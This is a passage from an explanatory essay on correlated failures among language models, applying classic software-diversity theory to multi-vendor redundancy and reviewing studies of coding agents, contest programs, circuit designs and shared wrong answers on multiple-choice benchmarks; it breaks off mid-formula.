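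Using two methods can be worthwhile even if the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, a pair with one version from each method fails together no more often than the average of a pair from A and a pair from B. If pairs from A fail together as often as pairs from B, mixing the methods does no harm on average, and it helps whenever their difficulty functions differ.

If one method is much worse, this advantage can disappear. In the worked example, when the first version from method A fails on a task, a second version from method A also fails 43% of the time. A version from another method that fails independently on half of all tasks would also fail 50% of the time, so it would be a worse partner. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses make a better pair than the two best methods.

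A majority vote among three different programs can fail more often than a vote among three copies of one program. Suppose there are three rare kinds of task, each making up 1% of the work, and each program always fails on a different two of the three kinds. Each program fails on 2% of the work, and so would three copies of it. But on any rare task, two of the three different programs fail, so their vote fails on 3%. Littlewood and colleagues mention that such cases exist, while for a pair that fails only when both programs fail, adding a different second program never does worse than duplicating the first.

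### Vendors as methods

This theory was about people writing programs, but we can apply it to language models by treating each vendor's model as a method and each run of the model as a version drawn from it. This is an interpretation, and the match is imperfect. For instance, a vendor sells several models, and two agent vendors may use the same one. If they do, the two difficulty functions could be almost identical, and the buyer would be close to Eckhardt and Lee's case despite buying from two companies.

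On this reading, two separate runs on the same task do not influence each other, so their failures are independent given the task. What the two vendors have in common affects the covariance of their failures across tasks. For example, a false claim in both companies' training data raises it. How much a second vendor helps depends on how far its difficulty function differs from the first vendor's, which has to be measured.

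Two papers give this reading some support. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) models repeated attempts by one language model as Eckhardt and Lee model program versions, so the covariance between two attempts equals the variance of the model's success rate across questions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that failures are more correlated between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, though programs from different models also frequently fail on the same inputs. This is the expected pattern if the models' difficulty functions differ but have a positive covariance.

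θ(x) is also easier to estimate for language models than for human programmers. With human programmers, a researcher would need many separately written programs for the same task, which Littlewood and colleagues thought was unlikely to be feasible for a new project. A researcher can run a language model a hundred times and count the failures.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared programs generated by language models with old submissions by human programmers on three small programming problems. On one problem, over 40% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, while only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models failed on them. In some groups of programs for this problem, pairs of one human program and one generated program failed together less often than they would if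 their failures were independent. The exercises were simple, and the models may have seen them in training. The result also concerns people and models, so it doesn't show that two vendors' models differ as much from each other.

The theory fits better when the second model redoes the task than when it reviews the first model's answer. A reviewer's chance of failing may depend on what the first model wrote as well as on the task. For example, a persuasive wrong answer could mislead a reviewer that would have got the task right on its own. The covariance formula would then leave out part of the dependence between the two models' failures.

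It also describes averages over many versions, whereas a buyer has two particular systems. Two particular programs may by chance never fail together, even though the methods that produced them usually give dependent failures. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads from two coin tosses, which doesn't prove that the coin is biased. Littlewood and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for a particular pair, replacing the covariance of the difficulty functions with the covariance of the two systems' actual failures.

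These formulas show that engineers can't assume the covariance is zero, but they don't give its size. They are compatible with every row of the table above, and only tests on real systems can show which row is closest.

The theory also doesn't distinguish between two different wrong outputs and two identical ones. Eckhardt and Lee counted both as coincident errors because they had flight control in mind, and they assumed that if an aircraft's programs disagreed and none was right, nothing else could take over in time. Identical errors matter far more to a buyer who compares two models' answers, because the comparison can't detect them. In the first row of the table, both versions fail on 251 of 10,000 tasks. The comparison misses about 25 of these failures if the wrong answers match in a tenth of them, and about 200 if they match in four-fifths.

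## Repeating the test with programs written by AI models

A language model can write a program in minutes, so researchers can now produce dozens of versions of one program, or hundreds of programs for each of many small problems, and count how often they fail together.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), one of the first attempts, had the narrower aim of protecting against bugs in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code. It used a language model to rewrite 30 functions from real C programs, and kept only the variants that a checking tool proved equivalent to the original. Running several variants side by side helps because a compiler bug is unlikely to affect all of them. It does not protect against a mistake in the original function, since every variant reproduces that mistake.

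Two larger studies followed in the summer of 2026. In both, the models worked from a written description of the task, as Knight and Leveson's students had, so they could misunderstand it in the same way.

### The 1986 specification given to coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is software that lets a language model write, run and correct code by itself. The study used five: Cursor with its own Composer models, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini agent, and OpenCode, which ran Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma models. The five agents ran 23 models in total. Each model wrote the missile program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

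The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, along with fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing numbers to a limited precision. Ron and colleagues did not suggest any algorithm. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random test cases to take part, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced one that passed. Most of the others failed in obvious ways. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong result on a test case.

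Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on one million random inputs and compared the same 241 true-or-false results with those of a new reference program. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. Twenty failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs each, and the remaining one failed on 10,469, about 1% of the inputs.

The average version failed on 387 inputs, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. Shape of Code cautions against concluding that models write more reliable programs than people, because people in later experiments also had much lower error rates than the 1986 students.

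### How often the programs failed together

Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 115.36 times. The difference gives a value of 29.20 for Knight and Leveson's z statistic, so Ron and colleagues rejected independence.

The observed count is 3.7 times the expected count, compared with about ten times for the students. The lower ratio is not good evidence that the agents' programs were closer to independent than the students' were.

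Part of the problem is a very unreliable version. It failed 10,469 times and the other 47 failed 8,128 times combined, so pairing it with the rest produces about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31. The observed number stays at 429, because at least two other versions failed on every one of those inputs, and the ratio of observed to expected coincidences rises to about 14.

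The test also counts each input once, however many versions fail on it. In 1986 most coincident failures involved two, three or four versions. In 2026, 18 of the 21 versions that ever failed did so on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those 18 failed on nothing else. (Ron and colleagues do not give the figures 18 and 16, but both follow from their counts of failing groups and of pairs with identical failures.) These inputs add 419 to the count, the same as if only two versions had failed on each.

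A fairer comparison is how often, for two versions chosen at random, the second fails where the first has failed. The last two rows of this table come from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
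| Number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Chance that a second version fails where the first failed | 1.8% | 15% |
| Dependency factor for two random versions | about 36 | about 550 |

By this measure, the agents' programs depended on each other much more than the students' programs did. Leaving out the worst version raises the 15% to about 30%.

All of this comes from one mistake, though. If no version had made it and the other failures had stayed the same, two or more versions would have failed together on only ten inputs, about the number that independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's test would have shown nothing unusual. The size of the dependency factor is therefore weak evidence about other programming tasks. The more informative result is that 18 of 48 programs, written by several vendors' models in three languages, contained the same mistake.

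### The circle mistake

Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points. Many of the programs instead found the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

If a triangle has no angle greater than 90 degrees, the smallest circle that encloses its three corners is also its circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. In a flat triangle the two circles can be very different. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. It passes through the first two points and contains the third. The circumcircle has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the specification requires a program to check whether the points fit in a circle of radius 8, the correct output is yes,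 but a program that uses the circumcircle outputs no.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's Pascal version first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the given circle. In the example, the greatest distance is 10 and the diameter is 16, so the points pass. The program then calculates a circumcircle radius of 13 and rejects the points.

Tests would rarely find this mistake. It causes a failure only when the triangle is flat enough and the given radius is between the radii of the two circles. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random test cases.

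Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. This seems right for a less common fault, which affected programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specification does not settle whether a program should measure the angle at a point from the inside or the outside. The two methods give different results only in borderline cases, so these failures, like those ORA questioned, depend on which method the reference program uses.

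The circle mistake is different because fitting three points inside a circle has only one reasonable meaning, which the 27 versions that never failed all implemented. A warning in the specification about flat triangles might have prevented the mistake, but someone would first have had to notice that the mistake was likely.

### Changing the agent or the language

For each pair of versions, Ron and colleagues calculated a correlation, φ, between the two versions' failures across inputs. It is 1 when both versions fail on exactly the same inputs, and close to 0 when their failures hardly overlap. It is undefined when either version never fails, which was the case for most pairs. The same-language row below is the total minus the cross-language pairs.

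| Pair | All pairs | Both versions sometimes fail | Identical failures (φ = 1) | φ zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 221 | 52 | 34 | 6 |
| Different agents | 907 | 158 | 87 | 50 |
| Same language | 367 | 64 | 40 | 16 |
| Different languages | 761 | 146 | 81 | 40 |

About 11% of pairs had identical failures, whether or not the two programs were in the same language. One would expect this from a mistake about geometry, which a model can make as easily in Pascal as in Rust. Shape of Code recounted the failures for each language separately and got slightly different totals, but also found no significant difference between the languages.

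Identical failures were a little less common between agents, occurring in 10% of pairs from different agents and 15% of pairs from the same agent. Agents correspond only roughly to vendors here. OpenCode ran models from both Alibaba and Google, so a Qwen program and a Gemma program count as coming from the same agent, but a Gemma program and a Gemini program do not, even though both models are Google's.

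The choice of agent could still matter a great deal. Every agent except Codex produced at least one version that failed. All eleven Codex versions that passed the acceptance test were correct on all million inputs, so comparing any other version with one of them would have exposed every failure. A buyer could not have known this beforehand. Each model also wrote only one program in each language, so the Codex models might make the circle mistake on another attempt.

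### What voting added

Ron and colleagues describe their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three.

The threefold improvement from voting is mainly due to the one very unreliable version. Its 10,469 failures are 56% of all failures in the experiment, and they raise the average well above the number for a typical version. In a group of three, the other two versions outvote it whenever they are both right. Without it, the average version fails on 173 inputs and the average group of three on about 123, so voting removes less than a third of the failures. If failures had been independent, voting would have removed nearly all of them, leaving fewer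 than one per million inputs.

About 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The other 31.5% failed almost entirely on the 419 inputs affected by the circle mistake, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs. Voting was very effective against faults confined to one version and greatly reduced the risk of choosing a disastrous version, but it did little about the fault that many versions shared. The circle mistake was in 37.5% of single versions, and 31% of groups of three had at least two members with it. In groups of five, a majority would still have it about 27% of the time.

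A buyer who compares programs and investigates every disagreement does better. If the first program contains the circle mistake, 17 of the other 47 contain it too, so a second program picked at random is a poor check and would fail to reveal the mistake about 36% of the time. Among all groups of three programs, only 5% have the mistake in all three.

The experiment used only one problem, and its specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions in training. Ron and colleagues also took only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so they could not tell whether a model makes the circle mistake every time or only occasionally. They note that running the models again would change the exact counts.

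### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

The other large study has the opposite strengths. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Rodrigo Nogueira and three colleagues, July 2026) used many problems and repeated samples, but the problems were small and most of the models were modest.

The researchers started with 1,651 programming-contest problems. They removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the models to differ in interesting ways, problems with short solutions, and a few with more than one correct output, leaving 224. Twelve models then each wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompts, about 200,000 programs in total. One prompt only asked for the program, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional or creative solution.

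Programs first had to pass three basic tests, and about 41% did not. For each problem, Nogueira and colleagues ran the remaining programs on ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

To measure dependence, they compared the programs in pairs. Suppose a problem has T tests, and programs i and j fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of them. If each program's failures fell on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures would be

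E = FᵢFⱼ / T

If O is the number of tests that both programs actually fail, the pair's score is

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1))

Here V is the variance of the number of shared failures. Z is zero when the overlap is what chance would produce, positive when there is more overlap, and negative when there is less. For example, if two programs each fail two of ten tests, they would share 0.4 failures on average by chance. If both fail the same two tests, Z is 3.

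Unlike Knight and Leveson's statistic, this one accounts for how many tests each program fails, so a few bad programs can't distort the baseline for the others.

The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04. Of the pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, 65.9% had significantly more overlap than chance would produce. This percentage excludes pairs with a fully correct program, so it does not mean that two-thirds of all pairs are useless for checking each other.

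On edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of significantly correlated pairs to 71.78%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that programs fail together more on difficult inputs. The increase in the score is smaller than it looks, because the highest possible score is √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. The maximum is 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21. As a fraction of the maximum, the average rose from roughly 0.68 to 0.76. Having more tests also makes a correlation of any given strength easier to detect.

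The baseline assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, which is rarely true. Nogueira and colleagues treat this as a limitation and handle it partly by keeping the edge cases separate. It does limit what the baseline can show about why failures overlap, but shared failures harm a buyer whether or not test difficulty explains them.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared how much each kind of variation helped. Pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model on ordinary tests, and 0.78 lower on edge cases. Programs in different languages also overlapped somewhat less than programs in the same language. Changing the prompt had almost no effect (0.03), even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions.

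The best pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average score of 0.80. The worst, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two weaker models, had an average of 2.40. Both pairs combine models from different vendors, so mixing vendors can remove much of the overlap or leave most of it in place.

The stronger models generally had fewer failures in common with other models, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that many weaker models made. Studies of multiple-choice questions have found the opposite. Even in this study the advantage was limited, since repeated programs from one strong model still tended to fail the same tests.

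### Redundancy effectiveness

A correlation score does not measure how much reliability a second or third program adds, so Nogueira and colleagues formed groups of three and five programs for each problem and had each group vote on every test. A group got the problem right only if its vote was right on every test.

They then calculated redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivers:

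redundancy effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_ind − R_single)

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of the vote, and R_ind is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. R_ind is calculated by using each program's pass rate to find the chance that a majority passes one test, then raising that chance to the power of the number of tests. If single programs are right on 88% of problems, a vote is right on 91%, and independent failures would have given 95%, the vote gains 3 percentage points where independence would have gained 7, so the effectiveness is 3/7, or 0.43.

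This example is close to the real result. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, and effectiveness was 0.43 for three and 0.44 for five. The table shows effectiveness for groups that share a model, language or prompt and for groups that mix at least two of them.

| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
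| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most and improved effectiveness for all twelve. But even the mixed groups delivered less than half the gain that independence would have given. The pair with the lowest correlation, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better, delivering 0.59 of that gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a vote among five programs was less reliable than a single program.

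The reliability figures are hard to reconcile with other numbers in the study. Of all the programs, 40.2% passed every test and 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other, so about 68% of the programs that passed the screening were fully correct, not 88%. Averaging problem by problem might account for some of the difference. The comparison between mixed and unmixed groups is probably safer, since the same method produced both results.

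No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest model on its own before combining several. This is good advice for a system that takes a vote, because two programs from a weaker model can overrule a correct one from a stronger model. It applies less to a buyer who uses the second model only to find errors, because a weaker model can still be right on some problems that the stronger one gets wrong.

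A third study, by Almeida and colleagues, measured something closer to this. They divided the average failure rate of a single program by that of a pair, assuming that a pair fails only if both programs do. They generated the programs with 14 models, in four languages and at up to five randomness settings. Pairs were more reliable than single programs, especially if they mixed different kinds of program, but the size of the gain depended on the problem, the language and the settings. The commercial models all came from Google and OpenAI, so the study covers few pairs of major vendors.

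### Different failures with the same cause

Nogueira and colleagues manually inspected about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. They chose problems on which the programs overlapped a lot, moderately or very little.

Where the overlap was high, the shared cause was easy to see. One problem could be solved in a time that did not depend on the size of the input, but many programs took more steps as the input grew, so they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them. On another problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory.

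A buyer would notice failures of this kind without a second model, because the program returns nothing. Nogueira and colleagues still counted them as coincident failures, as Knight and Leveson would have. Some of the correlation in the Nogueira study therefore comes from errors much less dangerous than a shared wrong answer.

One of the problems with little overlap asked whether certain values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. Small differences between the programs determined which tests the mistake affected.

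The students' cosine mistake in 1986 followed the same pattern. Two programs with the same misconception may still disagree, so comparing their outputs may reveal it. However, finding no shared failures when testing two models on a small set of examples doesn't rule out a shared weakness, which may cause the same failures on other inputs.

The use of contest problems limits what one can conclude from these results. The problems date from 2021, so some of the models may have seen them in training. Nogueira and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the correlation, partly because a memorised solution would usually be correct and would drop out of the analysis. They also argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, since the specifications are clear and there is only one right output. That may be true for misreadings of the specification, but a large program can go wrong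 in many more ways than a solution to a contest problem, so two models' mistakes might vary more.

Apart from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS, the twelve models were mostly small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, and none was among the largest available. If stronger models do fail in more distinctive ways, the current ones could do better than these results suggest. The 2026 repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment included much stronger models, but it had only one program per combination, so it can't establish whether their failures are more distinctive.

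Both studies also had the models write programs separately, and neither had one model review another's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites both as support for treating a different vendor as weak evidence of independence. To measure a reviewer's independence, he proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which is in effect Bishop's dependency factor applied to an author and a reviewer. Suppose a model puts a flaw in 10% of its programs, and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws planted without regard to that model. If the two models' failures were independent, 2% of the programs would have a flaw that the reviewer misses. If the actual figure is 5%, the ratio of actual to expected is 2.5. Ghanem described a procedure for estimating the ratio but had not yet applied it.

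### When four models' designs agree

These experiments mostly count the inputs on which a program fails. But a buyer who has two models do the same task usually wants to know whether matching results are right. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NoTB* on designs for digital circuits, which engineers write in a kind of code.

Alvanaki and colleagues gave 78 design tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-OSS, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Coder, and collected five designs per task from each model. They then used a verification tool to try to prove which designs were equivalent, meaning that the designs would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. For each of the 70 tasks they could evaluate, they counted how many of the four models had contributed to the largest group of equivalent designs.

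| Models in the largest group | Tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 | 18 |
| Three | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 11 | 9 |
| One | 36 | 15 |

When all four models agreed, the design was correct in 18 of 19 cases. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 99%. Alvanaki and colleagues also report cumulative figures. The design was correct in 20 of 23 cases when at least three models agreed, and in 29 of 34 when at least two did, so accuracy fell steadily as the requirement loosened. The decline is less regular when each level of agreement is counted separately, but the numbers in the middle of the table are too small to mean much.

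Agreement among four vendors' models was thus good evidence that a design was right, but they agreed on only 27% of the tasks, presumably the easier ones. The one-model row contains only tasks on which no other model joined the largest group, so it does not show how reliable repeated samples from a single model would be. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from using different vendors.

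It is also notable that all four models produced the same wrong design. A circuit can be wrong in so many ways that four models making unrelated mistakes would almost never produce designs that behave identically on every input. That all four failed the same task is not surprising in itself, since each model passed between 56% and 60% of the time.

The results depended heavily on how the designs were compared. Alvanaki and colleagues repeated the analysis without the proofs, counting designs as equivalent if they gave the same outputs on tests written by a language model. The designs on which all four models agreed were correct 84% of the time with tests by Gemini or GPT-OSS, but only 43% of the time with tests by Claude. On one task, four faulty designs ended up in the same group as sixteen correct ones because Claude's tests didn't include the inputs on which their outputs differed.

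## Shared wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice question has only a few options and an answer key, so it is easy to see whether two models are both wrong and whether they picked the same wrong option. This is harder with programs and circuit designs, which can be wrong in so many ways that it takes a proof or a large set of tests to find out whether two models made the same mistake. Public leaderboards also keep the answers that hundreds of models gave to the same multiple-choice questions, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of pairs without running any models.

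Here are two imaginary models' answers to eight questions with four options each.

| Question | Answer key | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | Both right |
| 2 | D | D | D | Both right |
| 3 | A | A | C | Only B wrong |
| 4 | C | B | C | Only A wrong |
| 5 | B | D | D | Same wrong answer |
| 6 | A | C | C | Same wrong answer |
| 7 | D | A | B | Different wrong answers |
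| 8 | C | A | A | Same wrong answer |

Both models are wrong on questions 5 to 8, and they pick the same wrong option on three of these four. Their both-wrong agreement rate is therefore 75%, which is the share of questions both models miss on which they give the same wrong answer.

The rate doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Model A is wrong on five questions, and Model B is also wrong on four of them (80%). They give the same wrong answer on three of those four (75%). A buyer who compared the two sets of answers would miss those three errors, or 60% of Model A's errors (80% × 75%). A second model is therefore a good check if it is rarely wrong on the same questions or, when it is, rarely gives the same wrong answer.

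Models can often choose the same wrong answer even if they rarely all fail the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. But the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

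Some studies measure only how often models fail together. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams and found correlations of 0.39 to 0.58 between their results. If two models each miss 25% of the questions, a correlation of 0.5 means that the second misses about 62% of the questions the first misses. The models' results correlated much less with those of human test takers (0.09 to 0.13), so what makes a question hard for people explains little of the overlap between the models.

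### The leaderboard data

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, on a far larger scale. They took answers from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, which also covers closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

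| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Average both-wrong agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Chance baseline | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the baseline | 100% | 97.5% |

The chance baseline assumes that a model picks at random among the wrong options whenever it gets a question wrong. With four options there are three wrong ones, so when two such models both get a question wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time.

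Kim and colleagues also calculated how often two models give the same wrong answer among all questions that at least one of them gets wrong. The rate is 24% for two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies. Combined with the 60% figure, this implies that if the two models are equally accurate, the second is wrong on roughly 57% of the first one's errors and gives the same wrong answer on roughly 34%. A buyer who compared their answers would see them disagree on the other two-thirds of the first model's errors.

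The Hugging Face average needs careful interpretation because many of the 349 models are closely related. Users take a model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, train it a little further and upload the result under their own names. Kim and colleagues limited each such user to five models, but the sample still contains dozens of variants of Qwen 2.5. Two models that count as coming from different companies may therefore be nearly identical.

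Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate these influences. It estimates how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's both-wrong agreement rate when the other characteristics stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two average models from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
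| First model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Second model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Further increase if both are | +0.023 | +0.026 |

The Hugging Face starting value also assumes that the two models have different architectures. On Helm, when both models are wrong, two from the same company give the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy has a larger effect. The predicted rate of agreement rises from 60% to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

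Changing vendors may help a buyer more than the 2.2 points suggest. Helm's same-company pairs include very different models, such as Llama 2 7B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. A buyer who stays with one vendor would more likely run the same model again, or a closely related one. Two closely related Llama models on Helm agreed on 97% of their joint errors.

A different company name also doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. There were roughly 3,100 such questions, about 22% of the test, and the two models gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Palmyra X v3's total error rate was also about 22%, so text-unicorn missed practically every question that Palmyra X v3 missed. A buyer would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other.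 Such a close match suggests that the models have something in common, but the answers can't show what it is, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. In the Helm tests, models were asked to select an option directly, and the Hugging Face data record only the option that each model ranked highest. Current models usually work through a problem before they answer, which may correct some initial errors that older models shared.

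*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an earlier study, found a weaker effect among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions and up to ten options each. For each pair of models, Bradley calculated how many standard deviations the number of matching wrong answers was above the number expected from random choice. The lowest value was 2.97 and the median was 13.15. As with Knight and Leveson's z statistic, the high values partly reflect the sample size. In the median pair, both models were wrong on about 4,600 questions, so a value of 13 corresponds to only about six percentage points more agreement than chance, compared with 30 points in the Hugging Face data. Kim and colleagues seem to have used the same questions, so the difference probably comes from the choice of models or from how the two leaderboards collected the answers.

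### Tempting wrong options

The chance baseline treats all wrong options as equally attractive, which they seldom are. Suppose a test asks for the capital of Turkey and offers Ankara, Istanbul, Izmir and Antalya. Most people who get this wrong will say Istanbul, because it is the largest and best-known city. Suppose that 80% of the models that get it wrong choose Istanbul, 10% choose Izmir and 10% choose Antalya. If two models make their choices independently and both are wrong, the chance that they match is

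0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

This is twice the baseline of one third, even though the models choose independently. If one wrong option on every Helm question attracted about 75% of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally, independent models would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both missed, the average Kim and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their measure does not account for some wrong options being more attractive than others.

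Tempting options raise the number of matching wrong answers in the same way that hard inputs raise the number of coincident failures in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

Several experiments suggest that tempting options are common. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on four sets of questions under six conditions. In one condition, 66% of the models' selections were popular but wrong. In another, the relationship between popularity and accuracy was reversed, which suggests that popularity itself influenced the models' choices.

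*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the wrong option that each model had chosen in multiple-choice questions. The models then got between 30.9% and 58.0% of these questions right. The higher figure suggests that many errors depended on one attractive option, but the lower one is weak evidence of this, since guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. When the models marked several options as plausible on questions they had previously got wrong, the correct one was among them at least 78.9% of the time.

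Bradley removed the supporting text from nine reading questions with three options each and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and gave it only the options, it still strongly favoured some of them, so an option's wording alone can account for part of the model's preference.

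Models might also give the same wrong answer because they favor the same letter, such as C, but this seems to matter less. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and found a preference for certain letters, but it depended mainly on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Bradley likewise found that GPT-4o's choices varied far less with an option's position than with its content.

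A buyer who gets "Istanbul" from two models has the same wrong answer whether or not that option was misleading, but the cause matters when choosing the second model. If a wrong option misleads every model equally, changing vendors will not help. If some pairs of models give the same wrong answer more often than the options alone would explain, it is worth looking for a pair that does so less often.

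Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how tempting the options were from the answers of other models. They ran 38 models five times each on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they took all cases in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with the expected rate

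expected = h × pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates. If the models fail independently, the fraction is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. The factor h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the fraction is 0.04/0.36, or 11%. If h is 60%, the expected rate is then about 6.7%.

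Tieman and Markou then rescaled the results so that a pair scores 0 if it matches as often as expected and 1 if it always matches. They grouped the pairs by how similar in meaning the two models' answers to open-ended questions were. The average score was about 0.14 in both the most and least similar groups, so shared wrong answers were still more common than expected after the correction for tempting options. But the formula still assumes that the two models fail on unrelated questions, so questions that are hard for every model raise the score and may account for much of the 0.14.

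Tempting options raise the average, but pairs still differ, and those differences are more informative. Tieman and Markou also used a compression program to measure how far two models' writing followed the same patterns, beyond using the same characters. The pairs with the most similar writing had an average score of 0.167, and the pairs with the least similar writing had 0.086. They also picked four pairs to represent the range on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The uncorrected rate of shared wrong answers was 46.5% for one pair and 2.1% for another.

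### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to find out how it changes as models improve. It starts with the observed agreement. On each question, a model assigns a probability to every option, and the chance that two models would pick the same option is the sum of the products of their probabilities:

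c_obs = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

Comparing models' probabilities avoids treating a narrow preference as a firm choice. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ, but both models are almost evenly split between the options.

The next step is to calculate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let u be the average of 1/(number of options − 1). Then

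c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)u

The first term covers agreement on the correct option, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. Finally,

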